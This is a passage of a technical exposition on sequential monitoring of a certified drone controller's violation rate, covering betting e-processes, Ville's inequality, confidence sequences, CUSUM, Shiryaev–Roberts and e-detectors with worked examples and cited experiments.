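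λₜ must lie between 0 and 1/ε, which is 20 in the running example, because a larger value would make the wealth negative after a clean flight. At exactly 20, one clean flight would reduce the wealth to zero permanently, so Timans and colleagues require λₜ to be strictly below 1/ε. The operator must also choose λₜ before seeing Iₜ, although the choice may depend on all earlier flights. Someone who chose afterwards could bet only on the flights with violations and reject any claim.

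Let pₜ be the probability of a violation on flight t, given everything that has happened before. Under the within-bound claim, pₜ ≤ ε. Since λₜ is already fixed, the expected factor is

1 + λₜ(pₜ − ε) ≤ 1.

So M does not grow on average from one flight to the next, and its expected value never exceeds 1. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and does not grow on average at any step is called a test supermartingale.

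Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a bound on false alarms:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, suppose the operator stops betting as soon as M reaches 1/α. This means setting λ = 0 from then on, which is an allowed choice, so the expected value of M after n flights is still at most 1. If M reaches 1/α within n flights with probability π, its expected value after n flights is at least π/α, so π ≤ α. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. With α = 0.01, the operator sounds the alarm when M reaches 100, and the probability that this ever happens while the claim is true is at most 1%.

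The same argument works for any stopping rule, because stopping amounts to betting nothing from some point on. This makes M an e-process. The operator may look at M after every flight, stop because the season ends, or continue because the result looks suspicious, and the expected value of M at the time of stopping is still at most 1. An M of 30 at the end of the season is too low for an alarm, but it is still evidence against the claim. If the claim is true, the probability of ending with 30 or more is at most 1/30 under any stopping rule.

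*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) studies the claim that observations between 0 and 1 have a given mean m at every step. It proves that every test martingale for this claim (a process whose expected next value equals its current one) is a product of factors 1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m), where Xₜ is the observation. There is therefore little to gain from looking for a different formula. Many older methods use exponential factors, whose expected value is strictly below 1 even when the mean is exactly m, so these methods lose some evidence at each step.

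### The running example

Suppose the operator suspects that drift has raised the violation probability to 0.10. With λ = 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05, each violation doubles the evidence and each clean flight multiplies it by 0.947. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95, the probability of each outcome at a violation rate of 0.10 divided by its probability at a rate of 0.05.

Because only the number of violations matters, the operator can run this test with a tally. M reaches 100 as soon as the number of violations in n flights is at least 6.16 + 0.0724n. The threshold is therefore 14 violations in 100 flights, 21 in 200 or 43 in 500.

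The speed of detection depends on how fast the logarithm of M grows. If the violation probability is 0.10 from the start, the average growth per flight is

0.10 · ln 2 + 0.90 · ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207.

Reaching ln 100 ≈ 4.61 at this pace takes about 223 flights. The exact average is slightly higher because the last violation usually raises M above 100, but it is at most 257 because that violation cannot raise M above 200. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 160 flights.

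This compares well with a test at a fixed sample size. A binomial test with α = 0.01 needs roughly 400 flights to detect a rate of 0.10 with 95% probability. Ramdas and Wang give a similar comparison for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% probability of each type of error. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which updates the same likelihood ratio after each toss, needs about 139 on average.

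Wald's test also stops in favour of the null hypothesis when the ratio falls low enough. A monitor cannot do this, because the drift may start the next day.

### Choosing the bet

Each λ corresponds to a suspected violation probability q = ε + λε(1 − ε). The evidence grows fastest when q equals the true rate p, and its growth rate is then the relative entropy p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)). The table gives the approximate number of flights until M reaches 100 for three fixed bets. A dash means that ln M falls on average.

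| Suspected rate | λ | Factor after a violation | Factor after a clean flight | True rate 0.07 | True rate 0.10 | True rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.979 | 1,223 | 318 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.947 | – | 223 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 3.16 | 4 | 0.842 | – | – | 33 |

Betting too much is worse than betting too little. An operator who suspects a violation rate of 0.07 when the true rate is 0.10 waits about 40% longer than necessary, while one who suspects 0.20 may wait forever. With λ = 1.05, ln M grows on average only if the violation probability is above 0.0724. At a rate of 0.06 the certificate is false, but this test has at most about a 9% chance of ever raising an alarm. Timans and colleagues' proof that a lasting violation always leads to an alarm does not cover this case, because it approximates ln(1 + x) by x, which is accurate only for small bets.

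An operator who does not know what rate to expect can run several tests with different bets and average their values of M. The average starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1, so the threshold stays at 100. An average of the three tests in the table is always at least a third of the best one, so it needs at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more log-evidence. At a true rate of 0.10, this raises the approximate detection time from 223 flights to at most 276. At 0.07, detection takes at most about 1,515 flights, whereas λ = 1.05 alone might never detect the drift. The operator has to average the values of M and not the bets, because a single test with the average bet, λ = 1.54, would miss a rise to 0.07 as the larger bets do.

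A third option is to learn the bet from the data. Timans and colleagues use a formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas:

λₜ = (μ̂ − ε)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²), limited to the range from 0 to 1/(2ε).

Here μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the observations before flight t. The bet is zero while the observed violation rate is at or below ε, and grows as the rate rises above ε. The upper limit on the bet ensures that a clean flight never reduces the wealth by more than half.

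The formula approximates the bet that makes evidence grow fastest, but for violation indicators it gives a smaller bet. If μ̂ = 0.10, it gives λ = 0.54, about half the best value of 1.05. Evidence then grows by 0.0168 per flight, and M reaches 100 after about 274 flights instead of 223. The smaller bet helps when μ̂ is a poor estimate, as it will be early on. A bad estimate can delay an alarm, but it cannot raise the false-alarm probability above α, because the operator still sets each bet before seeing the outcome.

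The best option depends on what the operator knows. A fixed bet is easy to audit and makes sense if the operator must not miss a particular rate. In most other cases, an average over a few bets seems the safer default, since the operator knows in advance how much averaging gives up.

### Confidence sequences

The operator can also run this test for every possible violation probability m, replacing ε by m in each factor and rejecting m once its evidence reaches 1/α. The values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence. If the true violation probability is constant, it stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − α, because the set excludes it only if the test of that value raises a false alarm.

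Bets on a higher rate (λ ≥ 0) give a lower limit Lₜ, the smallest rate not yet rejected. The monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ > ε. If the bets are the same, this happens on the same flight as the alarm from the test of ε alone, but the operator also learns how large the violation probability is likely to be.

Suppose the operator bets on a violation rate of 0.10 against every smaller rate m, with α = 0.01. After 20 violations in 200 flights, the lower limit is 4.8%, below the certified 5%, so there is no alarm. After 30 violations in 300 flights, the observed rate is still 10%, but the lower limit is 5.6%, which rules out the certified 5% and triggers the alarm.

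The lower limit Lₜ is still meaningful under drift, even though the sequence no longer has a single true rate to contain. The test of m is valid as long as no violation probability so far has exceeded m. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, Lₜ never exceeds the highest violation probability up to time t. It does not bound the current violation probability, which may have fallen since.

Podkopaev and Ramdas take their lower limit on the current error rate from a confidence sequence. The betting limit assumes a common mean, so when the distribution drifts they instead use an empirical Bernstein limit, which is based on the observed variance and allows the mean to change. On data with a constant mean, the betting limit was tighter only for small samples.

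### Betting on safety

To test the above-bound claim, that the violation probability exceeds ε, the operator uses the factor 1 + λ(ε − I), where λ may range from 0 to 1/(1 − ε). Flights without a violation increase the evidence against the claim. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies this test to robots that keep a safety margin because their model of the motion is imperfect. The robot starts with a margin known to be large enough. For each smaller margin, the method tests the claim that the model error exceeds it with at least a given probability, and the controller uses the smallest margin for which the test has rejected this claim.

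In the worked example, the given probability is 10% and λ = 0.5, so a step within the margin multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a step outside it multiplies the evidence by 0.55. The evidence passes 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, after 62 consecutive steps within the margin. For the drone, with a limit of 5% and the largest possible λ, the test needs 59 clean flights, as many as a fixed-sample test, but a single violation ends the test. If the operator expects a violation probability of 2%, λ = 0.63 is better. A violation then multiplies the evidence by 0.4, and the test takes about 247 flights on average if the true rate is 2%.

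The risk may rise after a rejection, so Trakas and colleagues test against a stricter limit than they need and assume a bound on how much the risk can increase.

### Experiments on shifted data

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared several confidence limits on a simulated classification task with two overlapping groups. One group made up 25% of the original data, and they tested 20 other shares between 10% and 90%. They counted a shift as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than five percentage points. For each share, they ran 250 trials of up to 2,000 points, drawn in batches of 50. Limits that adapt to the variance of the errors detected harmful shifts more often than Hoeffding's limit, which always allows for the largest possible variance, and the betting limit detected them most often. In a second simulation, the share rose from 25% to 85%, increasing by ten percentage points every 200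 observations, and the empirical Bernstein limit consistently detected the harmful rise in average risk.

They also tested an image classifier that outputs a set of possible labels and should leave out the correct one at most 10% of the time. They added three levels of artificial fog to the images and tolerated an increase of five percentage points in this error rate. Only the thickest fog consistently caused an alarm, although all three levels changed the distribution of images.

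Timans and colleagues tested the betting method with the adaptive bet in three settings, with a risk limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%:

- An outlier detector had to recognise images that did not belong to its training data, and the share of such images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps.
- A classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to label images from 2013 to 2017.
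- A model of a ship's gas turbine, trained on data from a healthy compressor, had to make predictions as the compressor wore out.

In each setting, they monitored many versions of the system with different decision thresholds and ran 50 trials. One baseline replaced the betting factors with an empirical Bernstein process. Another raised an alarm when the running average loss exceeded 10%. They also tried basing the monitor on a sliding window of recent observations. The table shows the mean delay in steps, with one observation per step. The last column gives the share of system versions for which the running average raised false alarms in more than the permitted 10% of trials.

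| Setting | Window | Betting | Empirical Bernstein | Simple average | Simple average: too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | none | 563 | 807 | 408 | 4% |
| Outliers | 50 | 349 | 833 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | none | 262 | 324 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images | 50 | 239 | 334 | 101 | 6% |
| Gas turbine | none | 1,416 | 3,527 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Gas turbine | 50 | 394 | 1,077 | 146 | 9% |

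The betting method and the empirical Bernstein process raised no false alarms in any of these trials, although their guarantee permits a rate of 10%. This suggests that the threshold is conservative in practice, as expected, because a system whose risk is well below the limit rarely produces much evidence of exceeding it. The betting method was the faster of the two in every row. The simple average was faster than both because it makes no allowance for chance, but this also made it close to useless for outlier detection with a short window.

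Timans and colleagues also tried averaging ten observations at each step. In the outlier setting with a window of 50, this cut the delay from 349 steps to 176. But those 176 steps use 1,760 observations, so batching helps only if the observations arrive together. A drone operator who gets one flight at a time would wait longer with batching than without it.

### The cost of a long safe period

The calculation of 223 flights assumed that the violation probability was 0.10 from the first flight. A deployed controller more often works well for a long time before the environment drifts. At a violation probability of 0.02, the test with λ = 1.05 changes ln M by

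0.02 · ln 2 + 0.98 · ln 0.947 ≈ −0.0391

per flight on average. After 1,000 safe flights, M is about 10⁻¹⁷. If the violation probability then rises to 0.10, the evidence has to make up this loss before it can grow from 1 to 100. At 0.0207 per flight, that takes about 2,100 flights, with more than 200 violations among them. Each additional safe flight before the drift adds about 1.9 flights to the delay.

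Large losses come from the fixed bet, because the operator keeps betting on a rate of 0.10 while the data indicate a rate of 0.02. The adaptive formula avoids most of these losses by betting nothing when the observed rate is below 0.05. But it reacts slowly if it uses the whole history, because the average violation rate does not reach 0.05 until about 600 flights after the drift. The gas turbine results show the same problem. The betting method had a mean delay of 1,416 steps when it used the full history, which included the compressor's healthy period. The mean delay was 419 steps with a window of 200 observations and 394 with a window of 50.

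An operator can safely use a window to estimate μ̂ and σ̂², because the bets still depend only on past flights. But if the operator also drops old factors from M, Ville's inequality no longer applies. With the adaptive formula and a window of 50 flights, the test seldom bets before the drift, because at a violation rate of 0.02 only about 8% of windows contain three or more violations. The average growth rates then imply a delay of roughly 400 flights after 1,000 safe ones, rather than 2,100. The delay still grows with the length of the safe period, because the occasional bets tend to reduce M while the system is safe. To remove that dependence, the operator has to restart the evidence during operation and give up the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never occur.

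## Detecting a change after a long safe period

A betting test that has run since deployment must recover the evidence it lost on safe flights before it can raise an alarm. A test started on the day of the drift would begin at 1 and have no loss to recover. The operator does not know that day in advance, but can start a new test on every flight, keep them all running, and raise an alarm as soon as one reaches a threshold b.

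Each of these tests has a small chance of a false alarm, so over an unlimited period a false alarm is likely. The operator can still control how often false alarms occur. The usual measure is the average run length, which is the expected number of flights until an alarm when no harmful drift has occurred.

### The CUSUM recursion

Let Lₙ = 1 + λ(Iₙ − ε) be the factor by which flight n multiplies the evidence. This factor is the same for every running test, so the test that leads before a flight still leads after it. Only the newest test, which starts at 1, can take over. The operator therefore has to store just one number, the value of the leading test:

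Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), with M₀ = 0.

E. S. Page proposed this procedure, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. The name fits the logarithmic form, which Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, use:

Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + ln Lₙ, 0), with W₀ = 0.

The alarm sounds when W reaches ln b. With the bet λ = 1.05, a violation has a factor of 2 and adds 0.693 to W, while a clean flight has a factor of 0.947 and subtracts 0.054. The table covers eight flights, and its last column shows the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, explained below.

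| Flight | Outcome | CUSUM, M | Logarithmic form, W | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.947 | 0 | 0.947 |
| 2 | clean | 0.947 | 0 | 1.845 |
| 3 | violation | 2.000 | 0.693 | 5.690 |
| 4 | clean | 1.895 | 0.639 | 6.338 |
| 5 | clean | 1.795 | 0.585 | 6.951 |
| 6 | violation | 3.590 | 1.278 | 15.903 |
| 7 | clean | 3.401 | 1.224 | 16.013 |
| 8 | violation | 6.802 | 1.917 | 34.027 |

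M is below 1 after each of the first two flights, so the next flight starts again from 1. The violation on flight 3 then takes M to exactly 2, compared with 1.80 without restarts. The effect of restarting is small here because only two clean flights came before the violation, but it would be enormous after a thousand.

An operator can also run CUSUM by counting violations. With a threshold of 10,000, the alarm goes off as soon as the last n flights, for some n, contain at least 12.3 + 0.0724n violations. For example, 20 violations in the last 100 flights, 27 in the last 200, or 49 in the last 500 would trigger it. The start of the stretch of flights that triggers the alarm is a natural estimate of when the drift began.

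### The running example with restarts

Suppose the violation probability rises to 0.10 after a long safe period. The logarithm of M then grows by 0.0207 per flight on average and has to reach ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, so detection takes about 446 flights, including about 45 violations. The delay is the same whether the safe period lasted 1,000 flights or 100,000. Without restarts, the delay after 10,000 safe flights would be about 19,000 flights, even with a lower threshold of 100.

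Wang and Xie explain why the limit on the average detection delay does not depend on the length of the safe period. The delay is longest when a drift begins just after a restart, because the CUSUM has not yet accumulated any evidence. If M is above 1 when the drift begins, the alarm comes sooner or at the same time. The average delay from a restart is therefore an upper limit on the average delay for every possible starting date.

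The estimate of 446 flights leaves out two effects. The last violation usually carries M past the threshold, which adds at most 34 flights to the delay. Restarts also continue after the drift has begun, so early strings of clean flights delay detection less than the average growth rate implies. With both effects included, the average delay from a restart is about 410 flights. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) proves a general bound that adds a term for the variance of the growth, which gives about 565 flights in this example.

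### Adding up the tests

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the sum of all running tests where CUSUM uses the largest. If Rₙ is that sum after flight n, then

Rₙ = Σ Lⱼ · Lⱼ₊₁ · … · Lₙ, where j runs from 1 to n.

The sum also follows a recursion, Rₙ = Lₙ · (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) with R₀ = 0, because each flight adds a new test with a value of 1 and then multiplies the total by Lₙ. In the table, R is 34 after eight flights, while M is only 6.8. R is larger because it adds up several tests with slightly different starting dates that all respond to the same violations.

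R is never smaller than M, so at the same threshold the Shiryaev–Roberts alarm never comes later than the CUSUM alarm. With b = 10,000 and a rise to 0.10, it takes roughly 240 flights from R = 0, compared with 410 for CUSUM. This comparison is unfair because the same threshold allows the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure many more false alarms. In an extreme example from Shin and colleagues, the operator never bets, so every factor is 1. R then increases by one per flight and reaches b on flight b, while M stays at 1 forever.

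### What the classical theory assumes and proves

The classical results compare procedures with the same average run length. They assume independent observations that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. In this setting, the best choice of Lₙ is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change distribution.

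In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its average delay in the worst case, over both the time of the change and everything observed before it. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay as the average run length grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM attains this minimum exactly for every average run length.

Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion is milder than Lorden's. It also takes the worst change date, but it averages over all histories that have not yet caused an alarm. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that the resulting delay never exceeds Lorden's. Pollak found that a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a randomly chosen starting value comes arbitrarily close to the optimum as the average run length grows. For finite run lengths, the exact solution was known only in special cases until Tajer's *Pollak's Minimax Quickest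 Change Detection* (2026) characterized the optimum in general and showed how to compute rules arbitrarily close to it. These rules resemble the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, but both the amount added at each step and the threshold can vary over time. In one model with yes-or-no observations, the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold, whatever its starting value.

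*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, reports a 2009 comparison in which CUSUM detected changes faster if they occurred soon after the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for later changes. This favours Shiryaev–Roberts for a controller with a long safe record, if the operator can set both procedures to the same false-alarm rate.

This theory requires a known distribution before the change, but a scenario certificate states only that the violation probability is at most 0.05. If an operator used the expected value of 0.02 as the known rate, the factors would be 0.10/0.02 = 5 for a violation and 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918 for a clean flight. CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 would then detect a rise to 0.10 in about 110 flights, but it would also raise a false alarm about every 700 flights if the violation probability settled at 0.05, where the certificate is still true.

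### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues removed the need to know the distribution before the change. Their central object, the e-detector, is a nonnegative process M that starts at 0 and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ, as long as the claim under test is true. An e-process has an expected value of at most 1 however long it runs. The limit for an e-detector rises by 1 with every flight, because every flight starts a new test with a value of 1.

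The bound on false alarms follows in two lines. Let T be the first flight on which M reaches b. If there is a positive probability that M never reaches b, then E[T] is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M_T is at least b, so

b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

The average run length is therefore at least b. An operator who wants an average of at least 10,000 flights between false alarms can set the threshold b to 10,000 without running simulations.

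Both procedures are e-detectors. In the Shiryaev–Roberts sum at any stopping time τ, the test that starts on flight j contributes only if monitoring lasts until flight j, which depends only on earlier flights. If monitoring lasts that long, the test is an e-process starting at 1, so its expected value at τ is at most 1. Its expected contribution to the sum is therefore at most P(τ ≥ j). Adding these probabilities over all j gives E[τ], so the expected value of the sum is at most E[τ]. The CUSUM value is the largest term of the sum, so it satisfies the same bound.

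This proof assumes nothing about the flights except that the expected value of Lₙ, given the past, is at most 1. As in the single betting test, this holds whenever the probability of a violation, given the past, is at most ε. The run-length guarantee therefore still holds if the violation rate drifts without exceeding the certified level. The rate can stay at 0.02 or 0.05, or vary between them depending on the weather or earlier flights.

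Shin and colleagues demonstrate this flexibility with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed that the average points difference was at most −1 per game before the change and wanted to detect a rise above +1. Their only other assumption was that no game had a margin above 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

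The guarantee is much tighter for Shiryaev–Roberts than for CUSUM. At a violation probability of exactly 0.05, each flight adds exactly 1 to the expected value of R, so the average run length equals the expected value of R at the alarm. That value lies between 10,000 and 20,002, since the last violation at most doubles Rₙ₋₁ + 1. CUSUM with the same threshold has an average run length of more than 700,000 flights if violations are independent. An operator who trusts the independence assumption could therefore use a much lower threshold for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the conditions before the change are not known well enough to lower the CUSUM threshold, because Shiryaev–Roberts then detects the change faster with the same proven guarantee.

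### When the new violation rate is unknown

The bet λ = 1.05 suits a rise to 0.10, but the operator rarely knows how bad the drift will be. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, because averaging preserves the defining inequality. The operator can therefore run several recursions, each with its own bet and restarts, and compare their average with the same threshold b. Shin and colleagues warn that taking the largest instead does not work in general, because the maximum over bets need not be an e-detector.

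The operator could average three CUSUM recursions, with bets suited to violation rates of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20. At a true rate of 0.10, averaging adds at most about 53 flights to the estimate, as it does without restarts. At 0.20, the average takes about 74 flights to detect the change, compared with 97 for the bet of 1.05 alone.

At 0.07, the average takes about 2,700 flights to detect the drift. With restarts, even the bet of 1.05 alone detects it, after a mean of about 3,300 flights, because the restarts limit the losses until a chance cluster of violations pushes M over the threshold.

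Shin and colleagues also give an algorithm that chooses the bets and their weights for a range of possible new rates. For the range from 0.07 to 0.20 and a threshold of 10,000, the main term of their delay bound at a rate of 0.10 is about 680 flights, compared with 446 for an operator who knows the rate. If no range is available, the algorithm adds bets as monitoring continues, and the number of bets grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. Each update takes one multiplication per bet, so a flight monitor could easily handle hundreds of bets.

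### Ruling out early false alarms

A rule with a long average run length can still raise frequent early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at time 1 with probability one half and at time 7 otherwise. Its average run length is 4, but half of all runs end immediately in a false alarm. In the running example, a rule could raise an alarm on the first flight half the time and on flight 19,999 otherwise, and still have an average run length of 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also treats the average alone as too weak and adds limits on false alarms by fixed dates.

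Alarms from e-detectors do not have this weakness. Ramdas shows that, while the tested claim is true,

P(T ≤ t) ≤ t/b for every t.

For the proof, suppose monitoring stops at the alarm or after flight t, whichever comes first. If the alarm has occurred by then, M is at least b, so the expected value of M when monitoring stops is at least b · P(T ≤ t). By the definition of an e-detector, this expected value is at most the expected number of flights monitored, which cannot exceed t. Therefore P(T ≤ t) ≤ t/b. With b = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% in the first 100 flights and at most 10% in the first 1,000.

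The same argument works when the end date depends on the data, for example because the operator ends the season early after bad weather. If σ is any stopping time, then

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b.

Ramdas calls this the optional-horizon inequality and proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying it comes from an e-detector crossing b. To construct the e-detector, let M be 0 before the alarm and b from the alarm onward. M reaches b exactly at T, and its expected value at any stopping time σ is b · P(T ≤ σ), which the inequality limits to E[σ]. This M is useless as a running measure of evidence, but it shows that an operator who uses only e-detectors can still obtain every alarm rule that has this guarantee.

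The converse does not hold if the alarm probability is limited only at fixed dates. In another example from Ramdas, with b = 10, a fair coin decides whether the alarm comes at a random time between 1 and 5 or at time 20. The probability of an alarm by time t never exceeds t/10. After the first step, an observer learns the result of the coin flip and the time of any early alarm. The observer continues to step 5 if an early alarm is coming and otherwise stops after step 1. This takes three steps on average, so the optional-horizon inequality would limit the probability of seeing an alarm to 30%, but the observer sees one half the time.

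The inequality also limits how sensitive a chart can be at the start, which is a drawback for operators who want high sensitivity then, perhaps because they have just installed a controller. Ramdas compares two control charts with an average run length of 100 for normally distributed data. One of them allows a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation. If the mean has already shifted by one standard deviation, this chart detects the shift on that observation with probability 0.389, while no rule that satisfies the inequality can exceed 0.092. The chart has to be stricter later on to compensate, and its worst average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for the other chart.

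### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

Some operators may still want to limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. They can give later tests smaller starting values, so that all the starting values add up to no more than 1. The weighted sum of the tests is then an e-process, and an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below 1%.

For example, the test that begins on flight j could have a starting value of 6/(π²j²). If drift begins after 1,000 safe flights, the test that begins at that point has a starting value of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and has to reach 100, which takes about 920 flights at a violation rate of 0.10. Every tenfold increase in the length of the safe period adds about 220 flights, so the delay still depends on it, but far less than in a single test.

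Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use starting values that shrink more slowly and prove that the additional delay grows with the logarithm of the safe period. Such a scheme has no finite worst-case average delay, because the drift can always begin later. The weighted version seems reasonable for a short contract with an expensive shutdown procedure. If a controller may stay in service for years, i.e. tens of thousands of flights, it is usually more practical to promise a long average run length.

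### Comparing the recent past with the distant past

The methods so far test the data against a known limit, the certified level. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) covers the case where no such limit exists and any change in a quantity such as a mean or an error rate matters. The method computes an ordinary confidence sequence from the first observation forward and, at every new observation, a second one from the newest observation backward. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same true value. After a change, the forward sequence still mostly reflects the old value while the backward sequence settles around the new one, and the method raises an alarm when the two have no value in common.

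If each sequence has confidence 1 − α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Guaranteeing an average run length of 10,000 observations therefore requires an α of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound on the average delay does not grow with the length of the safe period, but it holds only if there is enough data before the change for the forward sequence to have narrowed. In one simulated run with normally distributed data, the mean rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later.

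Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a version for harmful changes, which compares an upper limit on the original risk with a lower limit on the recent risk. After a long period at a risk of 0.02, the upper limit would be close to 0.02, so a rise to 0.04 would eventually trigger an alarm even though the certificate still held. The operator could prevent this by replacing the estimated upper limit with 0.05.

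The backward sequence takes a lot of computation because it starts with the newest observation, so the operator has to recompute it from the beginning each time instead of extending yesterday's calculation. For violation indicators, n flights require about n²/2 updates for each candidate rate. That is 50 million updates for 10,000 flights, which an ordinary computer can manage. Kernel methods compare whole distributions by measuring the similarity between every pair of observations, and Shekhar and Ramdas put the total computation for these methods on the order of n³. They suggest computing the backward sequence less often. CUSUM needs one comparison and one multiplication per flight.

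The usual constructions also remain valid in reverse order only if the observations are independent. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, therefore replaced the backward confidence sequences with forward ones, starting a new one at every observation. The procedure raises an alarm when no value lies in all of them. This change raises the guaranteed average run length to 1/α and permits dependent data. If the operator knows which values are safe, as with a certificate, the procedure can also raise an alarm when no safe value lies in all the sequences.

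They point out that their method generalizes Lorden's idea of starting a new sequential test at every observation and raising an alarm at the first rejection. CUSUM with threshold b applies this idea to the betting test. If the operator uses only lower confidence limits, with the same bets and α = 1/b, one of these limits first exceeds 0.05 on the same flight as the CUSUM alarm. In that case, the confidence sequences give no earlier warning, but they show how high the violation probability has likely risen.

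## Balancing false alarms against detection delay

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. According to *Beyond boundaries*, E. S. Page, who proposed CUSUM, measured these two risks by the mean time to a false alarm and the mean time to detect a change present from the start. An operator has to choose what kind of false-alarm guarantee to give before setting a threshold, because the choice affects how the detection delay behaves over a long deployment.

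### A lifetime limit or a minimum run length

The operator can either limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, for example to α = 1%, or require an average run length of at least γ flights. With a run-length target, a false alarm will usually occur eventually. If the violation probability is exactly 0.05 and the average run length is 10,000 flights, the operator should expect about ten false alarms in 100,000 flights.

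If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to α, the detection delay has to grow with the time at which drift begins. Suppose the first t flights are divided into t/d windows of d flights each. The first false alarm can fall in only one window, so the probabilities of it falling in each window add up to at most α, and at least one window has a probability of αd/t or less. If drift begins at the start of that window, the monitor can react within the window only to evidence that would almost never occur without drift. This evidence has to be stronger as t grows, so it takes longer to collect.

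Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove a lower bound on the delay of any detector. For every large t, there is a date between t and 2t such that, if the change starts then, the expected delay is at least of order ln(t/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the size of the change defined in the section on the shortest possible delay. The bound holds even if the designer knows the distributions before and after the change. Saha and Ramdas prove a similar bound by counting windows.

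The detector that Liu and colleagues propose achieves this logarithmic growth. It gives later tests smaller starting values, as in the weighted scheme described earlier. The test that begins at observation s starts at

πₛ = ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)),

which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. In the running example, with α = 0.01 and a rise to 0.10, a test with this starting value takes about 760 flights to reach the threshold of 100 if it begins after 1,000 safe flights. It takes about 900 flights after 10,000 safe ones and 1,035 after 100,000. The corresponding estimate for CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 is 446 flights, whenever the drift begins.

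Liu and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier method that learns a single sequence of bets. On simulated normal data whose mean rose by one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay grew from 24 observations to 216 as the safe period lengthened from 0 to 4,000. The new detector's delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the safe period was multiplied by e (about 2.72). They also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty, switching to corrupted images after 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images for the new detector and 245 for the earlier method. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) also obtains a delay that grows logarithmically, using a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time.

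A lifetime limit is especially restrictive if the monitor must learn the original violation rate from the data instead of using a fixed threshold such as the certified level. Saha and Ramdas show that such a monitor may never detect an early change. For a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 after only 20 flights, with α = 0.01, their bound on the probability of ever raising an alarm is 37%. There is too little data from before the change to distinguish the drift from a controller that always had a violation probability of 0.10. A certificate avoids this problem because it rules out 0.10 as the original rate.

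### False alarms per year

Suppose the operator makes ten flights a day, or 3,650 a year. The false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the average run length, so γ = 10,000 allows 0.365 false alarms a year, or one every 2.7 years.

For a general rule, this is only a long-run average, and the first year may be worse. For an e-detector with threshold b, it holds in every year. Ramdas shows that the time T of the first false alarm satisfies

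b · P(T ≤ m) ≤ E[min(T, m)] for every m.

The right-hand side is the expected number of flights monitored before the alarm or flight m, whichever comes first. If the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm, the same inequality applies to each new run. Summed over the runs, the expected number of false alarms is at most n/b in any n flights, and so at most 0.365 in any year.

A lifetime limit of 1% allows at most 0.001 false alarms a year on average over ten years of service, if the operator retires the monitor after an alarm. This average depends on the length of service, so the limit does not convert into a constant yearly rate. If 100 drones each have their own monitor and fly ten times a day, the lifetime limit allows an expected total of one false alarm over the fleet's entire service, while the run-length target allows up to 36.5 a year.

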